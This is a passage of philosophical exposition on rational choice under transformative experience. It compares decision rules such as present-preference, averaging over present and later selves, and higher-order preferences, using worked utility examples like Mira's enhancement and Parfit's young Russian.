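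Mira faces the same problem. Three-quarters of the people who have had the enhancement may value their new lives at 9, but she may belong to a group that responds differently. If she is unusually anxious, for example, and can't rule out that anxious people usually dislike the enhancement, Moss would say that her credence of 3/4 isn't knowledge. The objection applies mainly when the stakes are high, so someone choosing whether to try Vegemite can rely on the general figures.

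Pettigrew agrees that Mira shouldn't simply copy the overall figure, but he thinks she can include her doubt in the calculation. Suppose she gives a credence of 1/2 to the possibility that anxious people respond like everyone else, with a 3/4 chance of a 9. She gives the other 1/2 to the possibility that their chance of a 9 is only 1/4. Her overall credence in a 9 is then:

1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2

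The expected value of the enhanced life falls to 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 1 = 5, so she should decline. Belonging to a group that may be exceptional reverses the recommendation, but she can still reach one.

Moss could answer that the new credence still isn't knowledge, since Mira may have overlooked some other trait that matters. Pettigrew considers this standard too demanding. By that standard, hardly anyone in a high-stakes situation could know that rain was at least 50% likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. A doctor choosing a treatment that had cured 98% of patients in a trial would face the same objection, even if the experience was not a new kind for her or her patient. Moss's point is a good reason to look for evidence about people like Mira, but it doesn't support Paul's claim that new experiences pose a special problem.

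### Possibilities the chooser has not thought of

In her calculations so far, Mira has assumed that she can list what might happen. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, think transformative choices are unusual because this assumption may fail. A prospective parent lacks probabilities for the possible experiences and may not even know what they all are. She might later discover a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, in which she can still function reasonably well. She might also realise that her enjoyment of other people's company depends on how sociable her child is, a factor she had never considered. Steele and Stefánsson call such discoveries "awareness growth".

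They accept Paul's view that the change in what the person can understand is radical, but deny that it makes rational choice impossible. The chooser can add a "catch-all" to her list, which stands for whatever she has failed to think of. To value it, she asks how she would judge the outcome if she became more aware but otherwise kept the same beliefs and preferences. She usually won't know the answer, so she averages over the possible ones. In the simplest case, the rule is:

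present value of the outcome = sum over possible later valuations *i* of P(*i*) × the value that *i* gives to the outcome

Suppose Mira has a credence of 0.8 that the enhanced life will be one of the kinds she has listed, with their original average value of 7, and a credence of 0.2 that it will fall into the catch-all. She thinks a more aware version of herself would be equally likely to value the catch-all at 4 or at −2, an average of 1. The enhanced life is then worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and she should narrowly decline it.

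The 4 and the −2 need some basis. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who work on environmental policy, suggest a pessimistic rule that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson propose a more specific rule, based on how surprises have turned out in similar decisions. A person changing careers might expect surprises to be moderately good in some cases and moderately bad in others. This rule seems reasonable for careers and parenthood, which many people have experienced. It would give very little guidance to the first person offered a radical enhancement, and Paul's pessimism seems more justified there.

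Under this rule, Mira should defer only to a later self who is more aware and has not changed in any other way that would make her judgement worse. The rule also assumes that her present and later values are on a common scale. If the enhancement would change what she wants, Steele and Stefánsson advise her to consider only the later selves she regards as more enlightened. She would then face Ullmann-Margalit's problem again, because she can only use her present standards to decide which changes count as enlightenment.

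### If all the utilities are known

Suppose Mira gets perfectly reliable information about her values before and after the enhancement, so she can fill in her original table. Paul's epistemic argument no longer applies, because no number is missing. Paul might still call the choice inauthentic, since Mira learned the numbers without imagining the life they describe. That would be a reason to regret having to choose in this way, but it wouldn't show that the choice was irrational.

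Her preferences still conflict, as they do for Baumann's Simone. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such a change in preferences is a real problem for decision theory. But they add that the problem is unrelated to whether the experience is new, since people's preferences about familiar things can change too.

This conflict was not visible in the earlier calculation, which favoured accepting the enhancement by 7 to 6. The 7 came from the preferences Mira would have after the enhancement, and the 6 came from those she has now. By her present preferences, the enhanced life is worth 3. Even if more evidence made it certain, rather than 3/4 likely, that her later self would value that life at 9, she would still prefer to stay as she is, by 6 to 3.

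## Whether the chooser's present preferences can settle the choice

An instrumentalist, who thinks that practical reason consists in serving the ends a person has, can accept that result. Mira's present ends favour staying as she is. If she accepts the enhancement, she will change her mind, but she can treat that change as one more feature of the outcome and give it whatever weight it has for her. This is the simplest answer to the question of which preferences to consult. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, points out that the question is older than Paul's book.

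### Later values as facts about the outcome

Under the present-preference rule, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the preferences she has when she chooses. Those preferences should take account of everything she knows, including how the choice will change her. Under this rule, Mira should decline, by 6 to 3.

The 3 already reflects what Mira expects to want later. She might at first have given the enhanced life only 1, because she would lose interests she cares about. Then she learned how glad her later self would be, and since she cares somewhat about being content, she raised it to 3. If contentment mattered more to her, she might have raised it to 7, and the same rule would favour accepting. She shouldn't add her later self's 9 to the 3, because that would count her later satisfaction twice.

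A person's present ends can also include becoming a certain kind of person. Someone who wants to be less selfish has a reason to take a job that would make her so, even if her selfish desires count against it.

Chang defends a version of this rule. She distinguishes cases where a later event transforms the chooser from cases where the act of choosing does, through a kind of commitment. She argues that later events pose no special difficulty for standard theory, which requires only that the rationality of a choice depend on the value of the options, not that people keep the same preferences all their lives. A prospective parent can talk to friends who had children without wanting them and look up how parenthood changes people's attitudes to work. Her present preferences then determine how she weighs this evidence. If she learns that she might be miserable as a parent but deceive herself about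 it, and she strongly prefers never to be self-deceived, she has a stronger reason to remain childless.

Chang mentions other answers that standard theory could give. One is to rank the person's present and later preferences by a "master" utility function, the one she would have if she knew all the relevant facts about her life. Another is a principle of postponing the choice where possible. Chang concludes that the theory stands until someone shows that such answers fail.

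This is a good reply to the claim that decision theory breaks down, but present preferences and a master function can give conflicting answers. Mira's present preferences favour declining, while a master function might rank her enhanced preferences higher and favour accepting. The present-preference rule therefore needs further support.

The idea that present preferences can settle the choice may come from the Humean view that people have a reason to do something only if it serves a desire they have now. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* defends this view against an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone has a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Nagel thought it clearly irrational to act on such a desire. But a Humean can't simply ignore present desires about the future, because on this view they give people their reason to save for old age.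 The paper argues that the view, correctly understood, can account both for prudence and for acting on desires like the one for the persimmon.

Erik's theme park ticket raises the same problem. It would cost him £50 for a trip that he would love now but won't enjoy at ninety. He presumably wants the rides because he enjoys them. If enjoyment is his end, a trip he won't enjoy has little present utility, so he should keep his money, even though the present-preference rule may seem to favour buying the ticket. This answer works because Erik wants enjoyment at both ages, so it doesn't help when the end itself changes.

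### Why present preferences resist change

Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating broccoli, which he hated. The joke works because he objects only to the taste, which would no longer bother him if he learned to like it. But if a vegetarian who thinks it wrong to kill animals were offered a pill that removes moral concern for them, she could reply that she would then end up eating meat, and nobody would find her argument absurd. She objects to the killing, which would be just as bad by her present standards even if she stopped minding it.

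The vegetarian's reply is an instance of a general argument. If a person keeps her present utilities, she will later choose whatever option has the highest expected utility by those utilities. If her utilities change, she will choose whatever scores highest by the new ones. With the same options and the same information in both cases:

EU by present utilities (what she would choose if changed) ≤ EU by present utilities (what she would choose if unchanged)

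If a chooser's present and future utilities favour the same option, her later choice will be equally good by her present standards whether or not her utilities change. Otherwise, the change will make that choice worse by those standards. Anyone who ranks outcomes by her present utilities therefore usually has a reason to protect them, even if she doesn't value staying the same for its own sake.

There are exceptions. The change might bring something else she wants, such as a better memory, or she might already want to have different preferences. Mira's 3 includes any such benefits, and they are too small to outweigh what she would lose.

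### Parfit's young Russian

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who takes this reasoning seriously. Beck (1989) quotes the case in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

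The present-preference rule supports his plan. Suppose he values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and has a credence of 0.4 that his ideals will last. If he does nothing, the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. If he signs, it is 10, so signing is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 6 units of utility. But if his ideals fade, the same rule gives him a reason to get the document revoked. He would then work in middle age to remove an obstacle he had worked to create in his youth, and each step would be rational when he took it.

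Parfit thinks the wife should keep her promise. On his account, a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, which can weaken, and only the young man to whom she made the promise could release her. Beck objects that, on the same account, the young man has no right to sign away land that will belong to his later self, because nobody can bind someone else by his own promise. Beck adds that the wife will have changed too, and that a man who stops being a socialist still keeps many of his memories and character traits, so he may keep some right to release her. Christine Korsgaard, whose criticism Chang reports, thinks the promise puts the wife in an impossible position, because she must wrong either her husband's younger self or his older self.

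These objections concern promises and identity, and the present-preference rule doesn't depend on Parfit's view of either. The young man can accept that he will be the same person in middle age. He has a reason to sign as long as he now cares more about the peasants than about what he will later want. If he thought of his later self as someone else, that man's satisfaction might not count as a benefit to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God for the sake of eternal happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the unbeliever gains nothing from the believer's happiness.

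Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens, is an easier case. He knew their song would drive him mad, so he had good reason to disregard what he would want while he heard it. The Russian can't dismiss his later preferences so easily. Korsgaard argues that he must regard them as irrational, but Chang thinks his present and later preferences could both be rational.

### The charge that the rule traps people

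The young Russian's plan may seem admirable mainly because giving land to peasants is generous. In the reverse case, a callous young heir fears he will become generous with age, so he signs a document that will stop him from ever giving the land away. On the present-preference rule, his reasoning is as good as the Russian's. Pettigrew's Fernando falls between the two. His pension scheme offers him an irreversible option to give 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He favours the plan now, but he knows that in retirement he will want his children to have the money.

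Pettigrew thinks choices like these are hard because people want to obtain what they now value but also want it to be rational to escape their current values. Otherwise, he says, "a certain sort of parochialism or conservatism sets in". Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses Parfit's related charge that desire-based theories of reasons cannot explain why a person's future reasons already have authority over her now. Shemmer thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes do have that authority.

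The rule's result also depends on where a person starts. Suppose a woman who is already enhanced, and has the preferences in the second row of Mira's table, is offered a return to ordinary life. Under the rule, she should decline, by 9 to 2. Mira should therefore remain unenhanced and this woman should remain enhanced, although they are choosing between the same two lives.

An instrumentalist can reply that people with different ends should make different choices. Many people also want to stay open to better values, and the rule gives weight to that wish. But the charge mainly concerns people who have no such wish. The callous heir doesn't want to become generous, and the rule gives him no reason to let it happen. A Humean would accept this, since on that view reason can't criticise his callousness, but for anyone else it is a serious objection to the rule.

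### Counting what each self gets at the time

The opposite rule treats every stage of a life equally. It judges what happens at each time by the person's preferences at that time, then combines the results, for example by adding them up. Under this satisfaction-at-the-time rule, Mira should accept, by 9 to 6, as long as the two numbers are on the same scale.

Pettigrew explains the appeal of the rule with the example of ordering ice cream. He prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays. If someone offers on Monday to bring him a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating ice cream equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. Defenders of the rule extend this to every apparent change in values. They think people have one lasting end and different things serve it at different times.

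That end is hard to identify for Aneri, whose values would drift towards conformity if she joined the police. The best candidate Pettigrew finds is getting what she prefers at the time. This makes the rule workable but creates a problem with desires about the future. His character Chinara is considering writing a novel. While writing, she would strongly want to have completed a book but care little for the writing itself. Once she had finished, she would stop caring about having written one. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the rule gives her no reason to write. Pettigrew thinks writing the novel could be quite rational, because every day she would be working towards what she then valued most.

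His other objection is that the rule makes it too easy to choose to change one's preferences. Under it, Aneri should join the police because the job would suit her slightly better in the end, however much her values had to change. Suppose a third clinic offers Mira an enhancement that would end her concern for her friends. She now values that life at −20 but would value it at 9.1 afterwards, so the satisfaction-at-the-time rule ranks it above the original enhancement, which scores 9. The extreme case would be engineering a person to be content. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would give up that value whenever another was easier to satisfy.

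This rule gives no weight to Mira's −20, and the present-preference rule gives none to her later self's 9 unless Mira cares about it now. Pettigrew tries to count both by proposing a weighted average of present and later utilities.

### Preferences about preferences

The chooser may already have a view about which preferences would be better to have. Pettigrew describes someone who would rather remain childless than adopt, but would like to be a person who preferred being a parent. On the higher-order view, this person should adopt, because adopting would give him the preferences he wants to have.

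Pettigrew considers two versions of the view. A person might choose using only her second-order utilities, which measure how much she values having one set of preferences or another, or she might add them to her first-order utilities. Suppose Mira assigns 2 to remaining someone who prefers ordinary life and 7 to becoming someone who prefers the enhanced life. By second-order utilities alone, she should accept. If the two kinds of utility share a scale and she adds them, accepting scores 3 + 7 = 10 and declining scores 6 + 2 = 8, so she should still accept.

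An instrumentalist would question the addition. If Mira's original 6 and 3 were her utilities all things considered, they already included any wish to become a different sort of person. The simpler rule then already uses her higher-order preferences, and the higher-order view adds something only if these preferences should override the rest.

Pettigrew doubts that a person's preferences about her own preferences should settle the choice. When the two conflict, she can restore consistency by changing either. He compares this with a person who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C. That person has to change one of these attitudes, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Likewise, someone who enjoys reality television and wishes he preferred Handel could work on his tastes or drop the wish. He might even hate the wish as a kind of snobbery,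 which would be a third-order preference, but being higher-order doesn't make a preference a better guide.

Higher-order preferences can change along with first-order ones, as they did for the man in Ullmann-Margalit's footnote who feared becoming boring. If Mira's would change in the same way, she would have to decide whether to follow her present higher-order preferences or her future ones. Third-order preferences might settle the matter, but they could change too, and the appeal to higher orders could go on indefinitely.

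The view works best for someone whose higher-order preference is stable and who already sees her present desires as a failing, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. People facing transformative choices often have no such settled wish. Baumann also thinks the view addresses the wrong question, since Simone wants to know whether to have a child, not whether to be a person who wants one.

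### Changing values as changing opinions

On another view, people's values are opinions about what is objectively good, so a change in values is a change of opinion. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she used to be confident that a life in music was very valuable, and is now confident that a life in physics is more valuable. A person's utility for an outcome is then the average of the objective values it might have, weighted by her credence in each.

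If values are opinions, people can sometimes treat their later values as expert advice. Effie, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay £50 now for a cruise when she is seventy. She thinks it equally likely that the cruise has an objective value of 9 or of 1, so its expected value is 5, the same value she gives to going without. She also knows that by seventy she will either love or loathe the idea of a cruise, and she thinks each equally likely. If she loves it, her credence in the higher value will be 0.9 and the cruise will be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 to her. If she loathes it, the cruise will be worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is also 5, so her present values and her expected later values agree, and she doesn't have to choose between them.

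They agree because Effie's credences follow the reflection principle, which requires a person's present credences to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. If she is sure that her credence in rain on Saturday will be either 0.6 or 0.7 tomorrow, and thinks the two equally likely, her credence today should be 0.65.

Erik violates the principle. He knows exactly how his opinion of theme parks will change, so if he trusted his later opinion, he would already hold it. He could reject the principle, which has clear exceptions. Someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may expect to believe soon that she is floating in outer space, but she shouldn't believe it now. A more plausible version applies only to later opinions reached rationally. If Erik follows that version and still disagrees with his later self, he must doubt that his later opinion will be rational.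 He should then rely on his present opinion and buy the ticket, which Pettigrew thinks is the wrong decision.

Even the weaker version may be too strong. Pettigrew imagines evidence that permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47 that the stock market will crash. A person could shift from 0.45 to 0.46 without learning anything and remain rational throughout. If opinions about value can shift in the same way, two sets of values can both be reasonable, and the chooser still has to decide which to use.

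Mira's position is harder still, because her later opinion depends on what she chooses, so she has no single later opinion to defer to. But on the objective-value view, she can usefully ask whether the enhancement would help her see what is valuable, as an education would, or merely alter her opinion, as the mushrooms would. She has a reason to trust her later self only in the first case.

### Glad or sorry either way

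People often decide by asking what they will be glad of. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a choice between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realises that if she works tonight, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old girl could argue in the same way that she should conceive a child now, because she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should wait.

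Unreasonable gladness explains some failures, as it would if a drug led someone to make terrible choices but kept her happy with them. This explanation doesn't apply to the girl, because her love for her child would be reasonable.

Harman suggests that the reasoning may rest on a reflection principle for desires. Roughly, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, she should have it now, provided she will then be at least as well placed to know the facts and judge their value. But the principle can only support a choice she has already made, because until then she can't predict which preference she will have. Since Mira would be glad of either choice, the reasoning would show both that she should accept and that she shouldn't.

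In an example of Pettigrew's, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The virus will be gone in two weeks. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she prefers having him to having any other, including the healthy child she would have had by waiting. Her preference would come from a bond with a particular child, and no such bond exists when she decides. The preference would be reasonable for a mother to have, but it gives Deborah no reason to conceive now.

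Mira's enhanced self may value the new life because she has grown attached to it, in which case her approval is little help to Mira in deciding whether to accept. Her approval is more helpful if she values the life because she understands something Mira doesn't.

Cheragh, the novelist whose standards will rise if she writes her book, would regret either choice, as these invented utilities show:

| Cheragh's preferences | Writing the novel | Not writing it |
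|---|---|---|
| Those she has now, and will keep if she doesn't write | 6 | 4 |
| Those she will have if she writes | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to write a novel, and writing it would change her standards. By her present standards, writing it scores 6 and not writing it scores 4. By the standards she would have afterwards, those scores would be 2 and 5, so she would regret either choice. Under the present-preference rule, she should write the novel, because 6 is higher than 4. Under the satisfaction-at-the-time rule, she should not, because she would score her choice 4 if she kept her present standards by not writing, but only 2 if she wrote the novel and acquired the new ones.

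Mira's two regrets may not deserve equal weight. If higher literary standards mean better judgement, her later opinion is evidence that the novel wouldn't be very good, and she can use this evidence now. Her regret at not writing would then come from weaker judgement. But her table doesn't show that either of her possible later selves would judge better.

### Lives with no common measure

Baumann claims that neither option is better for Simone because he thinks there is no common measure for comparing how satisfied she would be as a parent with how satisfied she would be without children.

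One way to build such a measure is to give each possible Simone's least preferred option 0 and her most preferred option 1, then score her actual life on that scale. Baumann objects that the score depends on which options she considers. A person whose life scores 0.78 might hear of an option better than any she had considered, which stretches the scale and lowers her score to 0.58, but she hasn't become worse off by hearing of it. The two possible Simones would surely consider different options, so comparing their scores would be like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in a marathon.

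Baumann finds the same problem with happiness. One Simone might distinguish fifteen degrees of it where the other distinguishes five. Judgments of happiness also depend on a person's standards. Many people would have called Ludwig Wittgenstein's life unhappy, but he is said to have called it wonderful at the end.

Baumann doesn't think that the lack of a better option makes Simone's two options equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding a small gift to one would make it better, but a small gift would hardly settle whether to have a child. The options might be incomparable, or it might be indeterminate which is better. They might also be what Chang calls "on a par", meaning comparable but neither equal nor one better than the other. Standard theory fails in each case because it assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

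He limits the claim to choices between lives of roughly similar quality, so he can still say that joining the French Foreign Legion would be worse for him than carrying on as he is, because he would be miserable there. He doesn't claim to have proved that rational choice is impossible in such cases. He thinks many big decisions are like Simone's, though perhaps not most.

If Baumann is right, the satisfaction-at-the-time rule has a serious problem, because it compares Mira's 9 with her 6. His objection doesn't affect the present-preference rule, which compares only the 6 and the 3, and these belong to one set of preferences. For readers who disagree with him about setting aside Simone's present preferences, Baumann suggests imagining that she is young, has hardly thought about children, and has no preference yet. That leaves far fewer preferences for the present-preference rule to use. Even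 so, Simone may already care about her work, her money and her partner, and if those concerns all favour one option, she has a reason to choose it before she has any view about children.

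## Combining the values of present and later selves

Pettigrew takes both Mira's present and later values into account by comparing a person to a group made up of her selves at different times. Only the present self can act, and it will eventually pass that power to the next, but its decisions affect them all. It should therefore decide on behalf of the whole group.

### The averaging rule

In the draft of his book, Pettigrew turns this idea into a calculation with four steps:

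1. Describe each possible outcome in enough detail to include what the person values at each time in her life.
2. For each outcome, write down how much she values that whole outcome at each of those times, using a single scale.
3. Give each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average.
4. Average the results using the person's present credences, and choose the option that scores highest.

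As a formula:

value of *a* = sum over states *s* of P(*s* given *a*) × [sum over times *i* of weight(*s*, *i*) × U(*s*, *i*)]

U(*s*, *i*) is the utility that the person has, at time *i* in state *s*, for taking option *a* in that state.

Suppose Mira gives her present self a weight of *w* and her later self the remaining 1 − *w*. If she declines the enhancement, both selves value the outcome at 6, so declining scores 6 whatever the weights. If she accepts, her present self values the outcome at 3 and her later self values it at 9:

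3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Accepting scores higher than declining only if *w*, the weight on Mira's present self, is below 1/2. It scores 6.6 when *w* is 0.4 and 5.4 when *w* is 0.6. The calculation leaves out the 2 in Mira's table, which is how her enhanced self would value having stayed as she was, because that self exists only if Mira accepts, and then she isn't living the unenhanced life.

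If Mira is unsure how much she would value the enhanced life and her estimates average 7, as in the reply to Paul's argument about new experiences, accepting scores 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*. Accepting then has the higher score only if *w* is below 1/4.

These sums simplify a great deal by treating the rest of Mira's life as one later self, leaving out her past and assuming that all the numbers share a scale. They may also count Mira's later contentment twice, since it has already raised her present score from 1 to 3. If her later self is counted separately, it seems fairer to use 1 as her present score, and accepting then scores higher only if *w* is below 3/8.

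The averaging rule avoids the worst results of its two rivals. The satisfaction-at-the-time rule ranked the third clinic's enhancement above the original, even though it would make Mira stop caring about her friends. That enhancement scored −20 for her present self and 9.1 for her later self, while the original scored 3 and 9. Under the averaging rule, the third clinic's enhancement ranks above the original only if Mira gives her present self less than about half a percent of the weight.

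It also gives sensible answers in some of Pettigrew's other cases. He supposes that Aneri now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5, and would value police work at 10 once she had joined. Deborah can conceive now or wait until her virus has gone. Suppose she currently values conceiving now at 2 and waiting at 8, and would later value whichever child she had at 10. Cheragh's numbers are those given earlier for writing her novel.

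| Choice | Score | Score of the alternative | Wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira accepts | 9 − 6*w* | 6 | *w* is below 1/2 |
| Aneri joins the police | 10 − 7*w* | 5 | *w* is below 5/7 |
| Cheragh writes her novel | 2 + 4*w* | 4 | *w* is above 1/2 |
| Deborah conceives now | 10 − 8*w* | 10 − 2*w* | never |

Deborah should wait if she gives her present self any weight at all, because she would love either child equally and so her later love doesn't favour either option. Aneri's result depends heavily on the assumption that she would value police work at 10. Pettigrew describes police work as suiting her only very slightly better in the end. If she would value it at 5.1, she should join only if her present self gets less than 1/21 of the weight.

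### Why average the utilities?

Pettigrew could instead have combined the selves' rankings of the options. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining individuals' rankings into a group ranking can meet all three of the following conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No individual's ranking may automatically become the group's. And the group's ordering of two options must depend only on how the individuals order those two.

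Pettigrew isn't much troubled by this, since he finds the last condition implausible. His main objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one thing to another. Suppose three selves value one job at 10, 4 and 7 and another at 1, 5 and 3, so the averages are 7 and 3. If they instead valued the first job at 5, 1 and 6 and the second at 4, 10 and 4, the averages would be 4 and 6. In both cases two selves prefer the first job and one prefers the second, so a method that uses only rankings has to give the same answer.

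One could also calculate each self's expected utilities and average those. Pettigrew objects that people can agree on a conclusion for conflicting reasons. He imagines two historians working in different archives. Each has found one of a pair of documents that together would prove a controversial theory, and each doubts that the other document exists. Both therefore think the theory is improbable. Averaging their conclusions would still make the theory improbable, but pooling their evidence would show that it is true. Pettigrew concludes that it is better to combine the reasons first, which in decision theory are the credences and utilities.

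In practice he has to average only the utilities, because Mira's present credences already take account of her later ones if she follows the reflection principle. No such principle applies to utilities, so Aneri isn't irrational for failing to value conformity now just because she expects to value it later.

The philosopher Matthias Hild identified a problem with combining the reasons first. In Pettigrew's version, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which might be a biopic of the president or a drama set in the city. Maura would value the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biopic. Noni's utilities are the other way round, and she is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each therefore gives the film an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and both would rather go than stay at home, which they value at 0. But their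 average utility is −1 for both the biopic and the drama. If they average their utilities at that level of detail, they should stay at home, although both want to go.

Pettigrew shows that his own rule can also change its answer in this way when someone describes the same choice in more detail. He solves this by describing the outcomes fully enough to include everything the person cares about. This makes the rule consistent but much harder to use, because "the enhanced life" covers a vast number of possible lives, and Mira would need present and later utilities for each one that differs from the others in a way that matters to her.

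Pettigrew defends averaging itself by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further from people's views than it has to be. Omar values the cinema at 3 and darts at 6, Pepijn values them at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 and 1 would be poor, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three friends. If we plot these values on a graph, the weighted averages fill the triangle between the friends' points. For any point outside the triangle, some point inside it is closer to all three. Moving from a point inside the triangle always takes the compromise further from at least one friend.

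The argument depends on using straight-line distance, which Pettigrew defends with five further conditions. It also assumes that the friends' numbers are on the same scale. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which weights to use, because every point in the triangle passes the test.

Pettigrew adds that ordinary expected utility is already a weighted average of this kind. A version of the walker who knew it would rain would give leaving her umbrella at home a utility of 0, and a version who knew it would stay dry would give it 10. Weighting these by her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather gives the option's score of 4. This makes his rule look like a natural extension of the standard theory. But the walker's weights are her credences, which she can check against the forecast, while Mira has no comparable basis for deciding how much weight to give her later self.

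### Putting two selves on one scale

The averaging rule also depends on how the two scales are matched. If we halve the enhanced self's utilities as before, to 1 and 4.5, accepting scores:

3*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) = 4.5 − 1.5*w*

This can't reach 6, so accepting loses at every weight. Moving the zero has a similar effect. If we subtract 4 from both later utilities, accepting scores 5 − 2*w* and again always loses. Unless something ties the two scales together, Mira can get the answer she wants by choosing the units or the zero point.

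Pettigrew considers several ways of comparing the values of present and later selves. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing two people by imagining ourselves in each one's place, with that person's tastes, and asking which we would rather be. Pettigrew doubts that this works across a transformative change. He isn't confident that he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse for him than his child losing a job would be for his future self as a parent.

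A simpler method, like the one Baumann rejected, assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew rejects it too, because a man would raise the value of his lemon ice cream whenever he imagined a new worst outcome. The method would also make Mira's choice too easy if applied to her two options alone. Declining would score 1 for both selves, while accepting would score 0 for her present self and 1 for her later self. She could therefore never have good reason to accept, however slightly she now preferred her old life and however much she came to love the new one.

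Pettigrew also looks for something whose value doesn't change. Aneri prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and will still do so as a police officer, so perhaps her utilities for the two flavours could serve as fixed points. But utilities belong to whole outcomes, and eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer will be worth more to her later because she will value being a police officer more. Only the difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla stays the same. That is enough to match the units of her present and later utility scales, but not their zeros.

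His own solution is to compare the size of a change in values with a difference the person already knows. Mira now values staying as she is at 6 and the enhanced life at 3, a gap of 3 points. Suppose she judges that the enhancement would raise the value she gives the enhanced life by twice that gap. Her later utility for the enhanced life is then 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. If she also judges that the value of staying as she is would fall by four-thirds of the gap, her later utility for staying is 6 − 4 = 2. Two judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero of her later utility scale. Halving her later utilities would no longer give an equally good description, because it would mean that the value of the enhanced life had risen by only half the gap.

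Mira would need to know how much the enhanced life would rise in value relative to the present gap. If the rise is *k* times the gap, accepting scores 3 + 3*k*(1 − *w*), and it wins only if *k*(1 − *w*) is greater than 1. With equal weights, the rise would have to be more than twice the gap.

It is less clear how she could know it. Pettigrew thinks a later self can often judge how much her values have changed since some earlier time, but Mira has to decide before she has a later self to ask. She could ask people who have already had the enhancement, but their new values may influence how they remember what they used to care about. Their choices wouldn't settle the question either, because the risks someone would take for an outcome only show how much they value it compared with other outcomes that the same self values.

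Pettigrew can reply that utility is the strength of a desire, which shows not only in someone's choices but also in how much they hope for a thing and how disappointed they are to miss it. If he is right, there is a fact about whether Mira's desire has grown, even if she can't measure it exactly. This reply is convincing for Aneri, whose hopes and disappointments will presumably work much as they do now. It would be less convincing for Mira if the enhancement made her feel everything more intensely, since she might then be more disappointed by everything without caring more about any of it.

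### What could fix the weights

One natural idea is to give values more weight the longer a person holds them. Pettigrew built this into an earlier version of his theory, in the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014). He imagines someone at the start of a friendship who can commit to taking her dream job abroad in twenty years. She now prefers twenty years of friendship followed by the job, but by the time she has to leave, she will prefer to keep the friend. The longer she will hold that later preference, the more inclined Pettigrew is to tell her to turn the job down.

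In the post, Pettigrew divides a person's utility into three parts and treats each differently. Passing pleasures, such as a day at a water park, count only by how much she values them when they happen. Long-term goods, such as friendship, count by how much she values them at every time from now on, so duration matters. For moral matters, only her present view counts. Someone who is liberal about immigration but expects to become illiberal should therefore choose a liberal policy if she can decide now what the policy will be in twenty years.

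This division explains why Erik should ignore his present love of theme parks while the young Russian may keep his socialism. But it would also let the callous heir keep his callousness, if he regards it as the correct moral view. Pettigrew's book draft drops the division and gives each self a single utility function, so the weights assigned to the selves have to account for any difference between these cases.

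Weighting values by duration alone would strongly favour early, permanent changes. Suppose Mira is fifty and expects to live another twenty years. If she accepts, her present values will last only until the procedure, so *w* is close to 0 and accepting scores almost 9. Now suppose her past counts too, and she has held her present values for thirty years. Her old values then get 30/50 of the weight. Accepting scores 9 − 6 × 0.6 = 5.4, so she should decline.

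It therefore matters a good deal whether past selves count. Most people give their past preferences no weight. Blandine, the would-be physicist, seems free to ignore her old ambition to be a musician. But in his 2021 post for Open for Debate, Pettigrew suggests that a person may owe something to a past self whose sacrifices put her where she is now. If the young Blandine had spent years in a dull job to save for a life in music, and those savings would now pay for the physics degree, her old wishes might deserve some weight. The idea of owing a debt to oneself is odd, though, and someone who rejects it will have little reason to count past selves.

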